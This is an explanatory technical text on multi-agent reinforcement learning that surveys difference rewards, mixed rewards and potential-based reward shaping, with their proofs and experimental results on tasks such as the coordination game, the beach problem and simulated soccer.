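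### Estimating what would have happened

A designer who wrote the reward function can calculate the reward for actions that no agent took, if their outcomes are known. Otherwise, the agents have to learn to estimate it. Castellini and colleagues compared the two cases by giving one version of their method the exact reward function and having another learn it with a neural network. They ran each test ten times, with teams of three to eight agents on a 10-by-10 grid.

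In the first task, the agents had to spread out over an equal number of landmarks. With three agents, the learned version matched the exact one. With larger teams it fell behind, though it still beat COMA, an older method that computes the difference from learned Q-values. In the second task, a team of predators tried to keep a moving prey in sight. The learned version matched or nearly matched the exact one for every team size, while COMA did worse than independent learners with five or eight predators.

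The network's prediction errors help to explain this. To work out a difference reward, the network must predict the reward for actions that the agents rarely or never take. Each agent has five actions, so three agents have 125 joint actions in each state and eight have 390,625. The errors on randomly chosen states and actions grew with team size in the landmark task but stayed small in the predator task. Castellini and colleagues tuned the learning rates only for teams of three, so poorly chosen rates may also explain some of the decline. The exact version's success does not rule out the bias described above, because the reward in the landmark task depends on distances that change at every step, which makes immediate effects a good guide.

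In *Heterogeneous foraging swarms can be better*, Kaminka and Douchan (2025) studied robots that cannot observe the team's performance. The robots carry items to a home area, and each learns which manoeuvre to use when a collision is imminent. An earlier local reward encouraged each robot to minimise the share of its time spent avoiding collisions. Near the home area, robots on their way in should back off to let others out, but backing off counted as avoidance time, so they pushed forward and blocked the way.

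Under some simplifying assumptions, Kaminka and Douchan proved that the swarm collects more when its total avoidance time falls. They then derived a difference reward that penalises each robot for its own avoidance time and for the extra time it causes the others to spend. A robot can't measure that extra time, so it estimates it by multiplying the number of nearby robots by a guess at the delay to each. If the guess is zero, the reward is the same as the old local reward. The guess can also be the robot's own delay in the same collision, or the average delay of its quickest manoeuvre.

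According to the proof, robots should account for the delays they cause, but whether this helped in practice depended on the guess and the learning algorithm. In a warehouse simulation with ordinary Q-learning, the best guess was zero, so the correction did not help. With a newer version of Q-learning that allows for the varying time between collisions, the quickest-manoeuvre guess worked best. In hour-long runs with four real robots, the old local reward combined with the newer algorithm performed nearly as well as the best fixed strategy.

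### Adding team and local rewards together

A simpler option is to give each agent the sum of a team reward and a local one. Mao and colleagues tried this with routers that decide how to split internet traffic between several paths. The goal is to keep the load on the network's busiest link as low as possible, so the team reward is 1 minus that load. They computed two local rewards, each 1 minus the load on the busiest link in a smaller set. The "direct" reward covers only the links attached to the router, and the "basin" reward covers every link that the router's traffic can pass through. The table gives the share of ten training runs that converged.

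| Reward | Simple network | Moderate network | Complex network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Direct | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| Basin | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Team + direct | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Team + basin | 80% | 90% | 30% |
| Team + direct, with the local part fading | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| Team + basin, with the local part fading | 90% | 90% | 50% |

The team reward did worst in every network, and each sum of the team reward and a local reward did better than either reward alone. In the simple network, the direct reward failed because the most or least loaded links were usually two that led out of a router with no learning agent, which no agent's direct reward covered. Adding the team reward covered those links. Gradually reducing the local part gave the best results overall but needed careful tuning, and Mao and colleagues recommend the fixed sum for ordinary use.

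These differences are uncertain because one run out of ten accounts for ten percentage points, and the researchers call the experiments preliminary. More frequent convergence also did not always mean better routing. In the complex network, the load on the busiest link was 0.80 with the team reward and 0.65 with the fading basin mixture, but in the moderate network the basin reward alone gave the lowest load, 0.62.

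A mixed reward is also not always factored. In the three-site example, suppose A receives the team reward plus w times its local reward. It gets 14 + 10w at the 10-point site and 17 + 3w at the 3-point site, so it moves only if w is below 3/7, or about 0.43. With a plain sum, where w = 1, it stays and duplicates B's work. A mixed reward probably works better in routing, since a router that reduces congestion on its own links often reduces it across the network too. A designer who wants denser feedback without this risk can combine a difference reward with potential-based shaping.

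### Recent results with language-model teams

A plain team reward can still work well with enough data. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) note that earlier teams trained with PPO on the team reward alone matched methods built for credit assignment. They trained teams of up to nine copies of a language model, in which one copy acts as chief executive and hires the others as specialists. The algorithm compares a team's total reward with that of other attempts at the same task, and gives everything the agents wrote the same advantage, without estimating each agent's contribution.

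Over 200 training steps, the average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. Each task had 16 attempts and each update drew on hundreds of tasks, which probably averaged out much of the noise from teammates. The copies share one set of network weights, so they learn from each other's experience. The designers also added penalties for faulty tool calls and for hiring fewer agents than the budget allowed. They did not train a version with separate credit for each agent, so the experiment shows that a shared reward can be enough, but not that it is the best choice.

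*COSAC* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, though on only ten multiple-choice questions. It tests a method that estimates each agent's counterfactual contribution under three team rewards. The first is the share of agents that answer correctly. The second is proportional to the number of agents that gave the most common answer, but is zero if that answer is wrong. The third weights the first two equally. The method outperformed the others tested under all three rewards, with the largest lead under the second. That fits the case for difference rewards, because under the second reward the value of an agent's answer depends heavily on the others' answers.

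The choice between these team rewards also affects how agents work together. According to *s³* (2026), rewarding the average of the agents' results encourages them to solve the problem separately and then argue their way to a consensus. The paper's own reward depends on whether at least one agent reaches the correct answer, so a second correct answer adds nothing. Generating text reduces the reward by up to a quarter, but only when the team succeeds. If the penalty also applied to failures, a struggling team would do better to give up early.

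## Which shaping rewards leave the solutions of the task unchanged?

Suppose a chef in Overcooked earns 3 points for every dish it picks up and can put the dish back for free. Picking up and putting back the same dish then earns 1.5 points a step without producing any soup. Potential-based shaping removes this profit by charging for the way back. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that says how promising the state looks, and pays

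F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

each time the agent moves from state s to state s′. Let the potential be 3 while the chef holds a dish and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.99. Picking up the dish earns 2.97 and putting it back costs 3. The cost comes one step later, so discounting shrinks it to 2.97 and the round trip earns exactly nothing.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that a shaping reward of this form never changes which policies are best for a single agent.

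### Why the extra reward cancels out

Take an agent that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and collects task rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its return without shaping is G = Σ γᵗrₜ. With shaping, each step also pays F, and the return becomes

G′ = Σ γᵗ [rₜ + γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)].

Splitting the sum into three parts gives

G′ = Σ γᵗrₜ + Σ γᵗ⁺¹Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Σ γᵗΦ(sₜ).

The first part is G. Writing out the other two gives

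G′ = G + [γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + …] − [Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) + …].

Every term in the first bracket also appears in the second, because the agent enters each state once and then leaves it. Only the starting state has no entry to match its exit, so

G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

The agent cannot change its starting state, so shaping lowers the return of every policy by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. The previous section used the same reasoning within a single step, where subtracting a term that an agent cannot influence did not change its preferences.

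The argument works from any state, so shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by that state's potential: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s). If two actions are worth 8 and 5 in a state with potential 4, shaping makes them worth 4 and 1, and the first is still 3 points better.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any shaping reward that depends on the transition but is not potential-based changes the best behaviour in some task. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) build such a task with three states in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*. An agent can go straight from the first state to the last or stop at the middle one on the way. Potential-based shaping adds the same discounted total to both routes. Suppose another shaping reward gives 4 points more for the detour, and the task gives 2 points for going straight. The agent should go straight, but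 with shaping the detour earns 2 points more. The construction works for a gap of any size, because the task reward can always be set to half the gap.

Despite the converse, an event bonus can still be harmless, but nobody can be sure of that without examining the task. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Jenner and colleagues proved a similar converse in 2022 under weaker assumptions about transitions between states.

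### From one agent to a team

A team has no single best policy for each agent, since what is best depends on the partners. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, get round this by holding the partners' policies fixed. Agent i then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, and the derivation above applies to it. If πᵢ is its policy and π₋ᵢ are the policies of the others,

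Gᵢ′(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) = Gᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φᵢ(s₀).

Shaping subtracts the same amount, Φᵢ(s₀), from the return of each of agent i's policies, so the agent's best responses do not change. The team's Nash equilibria therefore stay the same, however many agents receive shaping rewards.

Lu and colleagues reached the same result independently and allowed each agent its own potential function. The designer can therefore allocate credit freely among the agents. In Forced Coordination, one potential could reward the supplier for onions on the counter and another could reward the cook for onions in the pot, without changing the equilibria. QMIX and VDN learn from a single team reward, and adding the sum of the agents' shaping rewards to it also leaves the solutions unchanged. This works because a sum of potential-based rewards is itself potential-based.

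The potential can depend on where the teammates are, since that is part of the state, but not on what they choose to do next. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. If each player instead receives the sum of both rewards, cooperating earns 6 rather than 5 when the partner cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 when the partner defects. Mutual cooperation becomes the only equilibrium, so the new reward changes the game and its solution, although that may be what the designer wants.

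Devlin and Kudenko argue that the same proof holds for agents with a limited view if the potential depends on what the agent observes instead of the full state. The cancellation only requires that the same number is added when the agent enters a situation and subtracted when it leaves.

### The link to initial Q-values

A Q-learner starts with an estimate for every action, often zero. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) showed that shaping with a fixed potential function has the same effect as starting with a better estimate.

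Imagine two learners. The first starts with all its estimates at zero and receives shaping. The second receives no shaping but starts with Q(s, a) = Φ(s) for every action. Suppose that, at some point in training, the second learner's estimates still exceed the first's by exactly Φ(s) in every state. Both now experience the same transition from s to s′ with task reward r. The first learner's error, the amount by which it corrects its estimate before scaling by the learning rate, is

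r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a).

The second learner's error is

r + γ max [Q(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′, so it can move outside the maximum, which makes the two expressions equal. Both learners therefore make the same correction, and their estimates still differ by Φ(s) afterwards. This difference is the same for all actions in a given state, so the two learners will behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates, as nearly all Q-learners do.

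Devlin and Kudenko extended the proof to several agents. The only change is that each experience includes every agent's actions and rewards. It makes no difference to an agent's teammates whether that agent received shaping or started with different estimates.

A potential function acts as a first guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects. A single Q-learner with enough experience will recover from a bad guess, but a team may not, because the guess affects what the agents try first, which in turn affects what their partners learn. Devlin and Kudenko cite Wellman and Hu, who found that the joint policy a group settles on is very sensitive to the agents' initial beliefs.

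### The coordination game

Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game with two agents, each of which can choose action a or b. On the first step, agent 1's choice alone determines whether both agents take a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, or a risky one. On the risky branch, they choose again and receive 10 if their actions match and −10 if they differ.

The agents can match on a, match on b or play safe, and Devlin and Kudenko count all three as equilibria. Miscoordination is not an equilibrium, since agent 1 could always do better on the safe branch. Playing safe is attractive because the risky branch is better only with a reliable partner. If the actions match with probability p, the risky branch has an expected reward of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10, which exceeds the safe branch's 9 only when p is above 0.95.

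One group of agents received a "good" potential, which encouraged coordination by assigning 5 to the start, 10 to the risky branch, 15 to the state reached by matching and 0 to every other state. Another group received a "bad" potential, which moved the 15 to the state reached by miscoordination. The discount factor was 1. The table shows the shaping reward at each of the three steps of an episode, where the potential is zero once the episode is over.

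| Outcome | Task reward | Shaping with the good potential | Shaping with the bad potential | Total shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 5, 5, −15 | 5, −10, 0 | −5 |
| Miscoordinate | −10 | 5, −10, 0 | 5, 5, −15 | −5 |
| Play safe | 9 | −5, 0, 0 | −5, 0, 0 | −5 |

The total is −5 in every case, the negative of the potential at the start. The two potentials affect when the agents receive points but not how many they receive in total.

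Devlin and Kudenko trained each group 100 times, for 100,000 episodes each time. Without shaping, the agents ended up matching in 72% of runs. With the good potential, they ended up matching in every run, and after 2,000 episodes they were already more likely to match than the unshaped agents ever became. With the bad potential, they settled on the safe branch instead and almost never matched. They took about 10,000 episodes to settle, while the unshaped agents took 29,000.

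The link to initial Q-values may explain why the bad potential led the agents to the safe branch. They begin as if miscoordination were worth 15 and matching were worth 0, so they try miscoordination first. By the time experience has corrected these estimates, agent 1 has probably learned that the risky branch loses points and stopped going there.

But no group with a potential-based reward, good or bad, settled on miscoordination. For comparison, Devlin and Kudenko gave another group plain bonuses of 10 for entering the risky branch's state and 30 for entering the miscoordination state. The totals below leave out the 5 points that every episode received for the start state.

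| Outcome | Task reward | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Miscoordinate | −10 | 10 + 30 | 30 |
| Play safe | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Miscoordination now paid best, and the agents learned to miscoordinate. The bonuses had created an equilibrium that the task did not have.

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Knowledge-Based, Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Devlin (2013) later reran the game with a safe payoff of 5 and only 500 episodes of training. Unshaped agents now matched in fewer than 10% of runs, presumably because they had so little time to explore. The good potential helped again, but to Devlin's surprise, agents with the bad potential did even better on average. Both potentials draw the agents onto the risky branch more often, which gives them more chances to discover that matching is rewarded. The lower safe payoff also reduces the value of p above which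 the risky branch is worth taking, to 0.75. A third potential, which encouraged the safe branch, made the agents play safe every time. A designer who knows what a potential rewards can therefore still mispredict which equilibrium it will lead to.

### Discounting and the end of the episode

The guarantee requires the γ in the shaping reward to be the same γ that the agents use to discount their rewards, which is easy to get wrong in code. If the designer of the dish potential leaves γ out and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the chef gains 3 points for picking up the dish and loses 3 for putting it back a step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 2.97 at the time of the pickup, so each round trip gains 0.03 points, and the chef can repeat it for as long as the game lasts.

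The end of an episode needs more care. The derivation assumed that the agent goes on for ever, but most training episodes stop. If an episode ends in state s_N after N steps, the agent has entered that state and never leaves it, so one more term survives:

G′ = G + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can influence where the episode ends, so this term can change its behaviour. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the step into the first is worth 100 + 10γ and the step into the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent chooses the second whenever γ is above about 0.1.

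The same mistake can create a new equilibrium in a team. Grześ took the coordination game, ended it as soon as the agents reached an outcome, and gave the miscoordination state a large potential M and every other state a potential of zero. Because the game ends there, M is never subtracted and acts as an event bonus for miscoordination. With a discount factor of 1, the agents receive M − 10 for miscoordinating. If M is 30, they receive 20, twice what they get for matching.

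Grześ sets the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends, so the shaping reward on the last step is always −Φ(s). This includes episodes cut short by a time limit. An Overcooked game stops after 400 steps, for example, and its final state is given zero potential even if the same state has a high potential in the middle of another game. Failing to do this matters little in a game this long. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving the final potential at 15 adds only about 0.27 points to the return at the start, compared with about 9 in a battle that ends after 50 steps.

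Setting the last potential to zero can reward an agent for failing while it is still learning. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) analyses a navigation task in which one agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. One of its potentials is minus the remaining distance, as a share of the distance from the start, so it rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal. Stepping into the lava ends the episode and sets the potential to 0. An agent that does this halfway to the goal, where the potential is −0.5, therefore receives a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only 0.12. Over a whole episode the shaping rewards add up to the same amount whether the agent dies or arrives. Only the task reward differs, and an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet experienced that difference.

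Adding a constant to the potential changes these immediate rewards but not the potential's ranking of the states. If the designer adds 1, the potential rises from 0 to 1 on the way to the goal. The step into the lava now gives a shaping reward of -0.5, and the best step forward still gives 0.11. The last step into the goal gives about -0.9, because the potential has to return to zero there too, so the task reward for arriving has to outweigh that penalty. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives how to choose the constant. The right choice depends on the task rewards and the learner's initial Q-values, even though the method's guarantee holds for any potential.

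### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential while the agents are learning, for instance because a program is estimating it from their experience. Researchers once assumed that the potential had to settle down before the agents could. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that it never has to settle, provided that the shaping reward uses the potential each state had when the agent entered it:

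F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ the time at which it arrives in s′. Each potential still enters the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so the terms cancel as before. Suppose an agent enters a state with potential 5, and the designer raises the potential to 8 before the agent moves on. The next shaping reward must subtract 5. If it subtracts 8, the agent loses 3 points for something it did not do.

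Devlin and Kudenko tested the proof with random potentials. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, they gave every state the agent entered a random potential between 0 and 50. In another version, the random potentials tended to be higher further from the goal. The agent learned more slowly in both versions, but it still learned the 41-step route. In the coordination game with the safe payoff of 5, teams with random potentials found the best equilibrium more often than unshaped teams, and none settled on miscoordination. The random potentials contained no useful knowledge, so their benefit must have come from making the agents explore.

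A changing potential is more flexible than a set of initial Q-values and no longer equivalent to one, because initial values cannot include changes made after training starts. For example, *MARS-RA* (2026) estimates how much each agent contributes to a team of embodied agents. These estimates change throughout training, so the method uses them as time-varying potentials.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a program that trains again on stored transitions can safely recompute their shaping rewards if it takes both potentials from the current function, since this amounts to using a fixed potential at that moment. Updating only one potential would break the cancellation.

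*MARS-RA* cites a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that is claimed to turn any reward into a potential without changing the best policy. But *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that Behboudian and colleagues showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy. The proof that shaping preserves the best policy relies on subtracting the same amount from the value of every action in a state. This method's potentials depend on the action as well as the state, so the amount can differ between actions and change their ranking. The agent then has to correct for the difference when it chooses an action.

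Shaping rewards can also preserve the equilibria without using potentials. *ARMS* (2026) proves that in deterministic games, a reward does this if it ranks whole trajectories in the same order as the task reward.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem identifies which joint policies are equilibria but does not predict which one the agents will reach. A task's best and worst equilibria both remain equilibria after shaping, and in the coordination game the choice of potential determined which of the two the agents reached. Whether the agents reach any equilibrium depends on the learning algorithm. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that independent policy-gradient learners are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in one class of games, which includes those where all agents share one reward, but that equilibrium may not be the best one.

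Potentials over states cannot help in games that last a single step. Every joint action in the climbing game starts from the same state and ends the episode, so each receives the same shaping reward, −Φ(s₀), and the agents remain stuck at a payoff of 7.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee anything about learning speed. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that a bad potential can slow learning without limit by steering the agent away from the useful parts of the environment. Wiewiora notes that when the goal is distant and the initial Q-values are too low, the time needed to first find the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. A potential acts like a set of initial Q-values, so it can cause the same problem.

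The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. With this shaping, the best action in every state has a value of 0 and every worse action has a negative value, so an agent needs to look only one step ahead. But a designer who knew these values would already have solved the task, so Lu and colleagues advise approximating them. How well designers can do this from their knowledge of the task is a separate question.

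With a team, even the ideal potential is ambiguous, because the value of a state depends on which equilibrium the agents play. The risky branch of the coordination game is worth 10 to agents that reliably match and 0 to agents that choose at random. A designer who gives that branch a potential of 10 is assuming that the agents will learn to match.

Deep reinforcement learning adds further complications. An actor-critic method such as MAPPO learns from the critic's error term, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Under shaping, a critic that has learned perfectly estimates V − Φ instead of V, so the error becomes

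δ′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s′) − V(s).

Once the critic has learned the potentials, they cancel and the update is the same as without shaping. Potential-based shaping can therefore guide a learner with a critic only while the critic is still inaccurate. Early in training, when the critic's estimates are close to zero, the shaping reward enters the error term almost in full and pulls the agents towards states with a high potential. This pull fades as the critic learns the potentials, even if the agents have not yet found the task reward. An event bonus, by contrast, keeps rewarding whoever collects it more often. This persistence makes it dangerous, but it may also help when the task reward is very hard to find.

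A neural network also has to generalise between states, and a changing potential keeps changing the values it has to fit, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* warns. Smooth potentials can also penalise progress. If a robot makes progress and its potential rises from 10 to 10.05 in one step, the shaping reward with γ = 0.99 is 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* shows formally that continuous potentials cannot always give progress a positive reward and setbacks a negative one.

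The main practical benefit of potential-based shaping may be that reward weights need less careful tuning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compared it with ordinary shaping for a simulated humanoid robot learning to run. The robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based shaping, but its learning was much less sensitive to the weights the designers chose. The study had only one agent, but if the result carries over to teams, it would matter a good deal to designers who, like most of those Booth and colleagues surveyed, find their weights by trial and error.

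## How much does performance depend on the quality of the designer's knowledge?

Potential-based shaping preserves a task's equilibria whether the designer's advice is good or bad, but the advice still affects how fast a team learns and how well it finally performs. The advice matters even for a single agent. *RECREG* (2026) compares two potential-based rewards on the same task, and the agent learned the best behaviour with one but worse behaviour with the other. Several studies have made the same kind of comparison with teams, keeping the task fixed and changing the advice.

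### The beach problem

*Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues, 2014) used a crowding task similar to the bar problem. A beach has five sections and 100 agents, half of which start in the second section and half in the fourth. Each agent can stay where it is or move to a neighbouring section. A section with x agents is worth x·e^(−x/7) points, which is highest when x is 7, and the team reward is the total for all five sections.

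The beach has far more agents than it can comfortably hold. An even spread puts 20 in each section and scores 5.7. The best arrangement puts seven agents in each of four sections and crowds the other 72 into the fifth, which scores 10.3.

The researchers wrote four heuristics, or rules of thumb, as potential functions. Each gives an agent a potential of 10 in certain places and 0 everywhere else.

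| Heuristic | Where an agent has a potential of 10 | Team reward if every agent complied |
|---|---|---|
| Overcrowd One | In its assigned section: 72 agents in the middle, seven in each of the others | 10.3 |
| Middle | In the middle section | Almost 0 |
| Spread | In its assigned section: 20 agents in each | 5.7 |
| Overcrowd All | In any section with 8 to 13 agents | Impossible, as five such sections hold at most 65 |

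Adding Overcrowd One to the team reward improved performance over the team reward alone, as expected from a heuristic that gives every agent its place in the best arrangement. But Middle did best of the four, even though the team would score very badly if every agent fully complied with it. Middle contains the most important idea, that most of the agents should give up on a good spot and crowd together, and the agents can learn the exceptions themselves.

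Overcrowd All lowered the team's final performance, probably because an agent cannot act on its advice. Each agent observes only which section it is in, and whether that section holds 8 to 13 agents depends on what the other 99 do. The goal itself makes some sense, since four sections with eight agents each would score 10.2.

### Adding potentials to difference rewards

Devlin and colleagues also tested two ways of combining potentials with difference rewards, which pay an agent for what the team would have lost without it. The first, DRiP (difference rewards incorporating potential-based reward shaping), adds a hand-written potential to agent i's difference reward:

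Dᵢ + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The second, CaP (counterfactual as potential), keeps the team reward G and uses the team's performance without the agent as the potential:

G + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) = G(s without i).

CaP therefore needs no heuristic about how to do the task, but like difference rewards, it needs a way to calculate how the team would have scored without each agent.

In the one-step version of the beach problem, agents with DRiP and Overcrowd One learned a better joint policy than any other agents. They also converged 23.8 times faster than agents with difference rewards alone, where convergence meant ten episodes in a row within 5% of the final average. This speedup is probably close to the most that advice can achieve, because the heuristic nearly specifies the solution. CaP performed better than the plain team reward but worse than the team reward with Overcrowd One.

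A poor heuristic also hurt DRiP less. Even with Overcrowd All, DRiP's final performance matched that of the team reward with Middle, the best heuristic for that reward. A difference reward already gives an agent a good deal of information about the effect of its own action, so the agent needs the heuristic less.

The researchers then let the agents move five times per episode instead of once. The best arrangement stayed the same, so Overcrowd One was still correct, but the team reward with this heuristic did much worse than before and fell below CaP. DRiP still performed best. The discount factor also changed from 0.9 to 1, so the extra steps may not be the only cause. Either way, a potential that describes the right outcome can become much less useful when the way agents reach that outcome changes.

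The reason CaP works is less clear. Devlin and colleagues say it draws agents towards states in which their teammates perform well. But in the one-step task an agent's move doesn't affect where the others go, so this cannot fully explain the improvement there. Using CaP's potential within DRiP usually gave worse results than difference rewards alone, which the researchers attribute to the potential adding noise but no information.

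They recommend CaP to designers who need the equilibrium guarantee and DRiP to everyone else. DRiP preserves only the equilibria of the difference reward, which may differ from the task's equilibria, as in the gate example. *Potential-based Credit Assignment for Cooperative RL-based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) builds a potential from what would happen if the agent were absent from the current step onwards, so the potential can count delayed contributions.

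### Knowing where to explore

The same study tested much vaguer advice on a second task. Four agents start near the centre of a grid and have to observe four points of interest near the corners. One point, chosen at random for each run, is worth 5 and the others are worth 1. An agent earns a point's full value within two squares of it, less as the distance grows, and nothing beyond ten squares. Only the best observation of each point counts towards the team reward.

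The potential was simply the agent's distance from the centre. It contained nothing about where the points were or which was the valuable one.

Local rewards did as well as difference rewards on a 10-by-10 grid and significantly better on a 100-by-100 grid, where the agents knew their position only roughly and 5% of their moves failed. The agents seldom got in each other's way, so pursuing local rewards did the team little harm, and each agent could easily tell which of its actions had raised its reward. Difference rewards may also have been too sparse on the large grid, since an agent that found a point received no reward if a teammate already had a better view of it.

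Adding the potential reversed the order. DRiP did best on both grids, and on the large one it scored 196% more than difference rewards alone. An agent in the middle of that grid is too far from every point to earn any of the three kinds of reward until it happens to wander far enough. The potential solves this problem by encouraging agents to leave the centre. It also improved performance with local rewards, but by much less.

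### Knowing the order of the steps

A designer can also have a planning program write the potential. Devlin and Kudenko (2016), in *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, did this for two agents that collect six flags from a building with seven rooms and halls and then go to a goal. The team receives a reward of 100 points per flag when both agents have reached the goal. Each agent can see only its own position and the flags it has picked up.

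The planner works with high-level steps such as "move from hall A to room A" and "take flag A". An agent's potential rises with each step of its plan, up to 600, the highest possible team reward. In a nine-step plan, each step adds about 67. If an agent strays from its plan, it keeps the potential of the last step it reached, so it can explore without an immediate penalty.

In one condition, the planner made a joint plan that gave two flags to agent 1 and four to agent 2. In the second condition, it planned for each agent as if the other agent did not exist, so both plans included all six flags. The two plans clashed at the second flag.

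Agents with joint plans consistently learned to collect all six flags and outperformed every other group. With individual plans, agent 1 usually abandoned its plan and went straight to the goal while agent 2 collected all the flags. This took longer, so discounting reduced the team's return, but these agents still did better than agents with no shaping.

The joint plan's advantage came from settling who would take which flag before learning began. Nobody had told the agents with individual plans how to divide the work, and Devlin and Kudenko tried several ways to make up for this:

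- **A competitive reward** got agent 1 to collect flags again, but each agent left after two or three because it could not count on the next one being there. Teams with joint plans got worse too.
- **High initial Q-values** made the agents explore more. Some teams with individual plans then found the efficient division of labour, but they took longer to learn. With 12 flags, training took so long that the researchers completed only one run.
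- **Plans with fewer or later clashes** sped up learning when the initial Q-values were high and improved final performance when they were zero. But someone has to coordinate the agents to write such plans.

Adding a third agent made the individual plans more useful. It started in the middle of the building, so fewer flags were equally close to two agents, and the team learned a sensible division of labour. Agents without shaping and agents whose potential counted the flags they had collected did worse with the third agent. The harm caused by conflicting plans therefore depends on the layout as well as on the plans.

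*Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping* (Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko, 2016) notes that in some earlier cases an agent would have done better to ignore a partly wrong plan than to use it. *Knowledge Revision for Reinforcement Learning with Abstract MDPs* (Efthymiadis and Kudenko, 2015) calls it unrealistic to assume that the designer's knowledge is always correct, and reports that single agents can quickly find and correct errors in their plans.

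### Roles and spacing in simulated soccer

Devlin's thesis tests two pieces of advice that any soccer coach might give. In keepaway, a team of "keepers" tries to keep possession of the ball in a small area while a smaller team of "takers" tries to win it. Three keepers played against two takers with fixed behaviour and learned where to move when they did not have the ball. Their potential increased with the distances between teammates, on the theory that spreading out stops one taker from covering two passes.

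Devlin tested this advice with two sets of inputs to the learner, and keepers that received it kept the ball longer. The improvement was very clear with one set and weaker with the other (p = 0.07).

Takeaway is the same game, but the takers learn and the keepers' behavior is fixed. Each taker repeatedly chooses between tackling the keeper with the ball and marking another keeper. One group of takers received the spacing advice. Another received roles, with one taker encouraged to tackle and the other to mark. The tackler gained 5 points whenever it switched from marking to tackling and lost 5 when it switched back, and the marker's rewards were the reverse. Both could still choose either action, and after training they mostly kept to their roles but occasionally departed from them when doing so helped.

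The table compares the two groups with takers that had no shaping.

| Takers v keepers | Pitch | Spacing | Roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 v 3 | 20 m and 30 m | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| 2 v 3 | 40 m | Better at first, worse after 8 hours | Better at first, worse after 8 hours |
| 2 v 3 | 50 m | Better for about 8 hours, then level | Better for about 8 hours, then level |
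| 3 v 4 | 40 m | Better | Less useful than spacing |
| 3 v 4 | 50 m | Better | Better |
| 4 v 5 | 40 m | Better | Learned faster, finished level |
| 4 v 5 | 50 m | Better | Slightly better (p = 0.09) |

On the small pitches, the takers learned so easily that advice made no difference. On the 40-metre pitch, the same advice gave them a head start and still appeared to help after an hour of training, but it eventually led them to a worse joint policy than they learned without it.

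Spacing continued to help as the teams grew, but the roles did not carry over as well because Devlin had designed them for two players, one tackler and one marker. With two or three markers, each also has to stay with the same keeper. The shaping reward did not encourage this, so the markers kept switching between keepers. A third group, which received both spacing and role advice, had the same problem.

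*Shaping Advice in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends this kind of advice to deep learning, using potentials that can depend on every agent's observations and actions. The advice is still a heuristic based on someone's knowledge of the task.

### Tasks with several objectives

Many real tasks have more than one objective, and advice can help with one at the expense of another. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues (2018) added a second objective to the beach problem in *Reward shaping for knowledge-based multi-objective multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Agents come in two types, and a section scores more when it has an equal number of each. A solution is Pareto optimal if no other solution improves one objective without making the other worse. The researchers counted how many Pareto optimal solutions each group of agents found in 50 runs.

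With 50 agents, there were 12 such solutions. Difference rewards found all 12, the team reward with Middle found 10, the team reward with Spread found one, and the team reward alone found none. With 100 agents, there were 19 such solutions. Difference rewards found 16 of them, and the other three found none.

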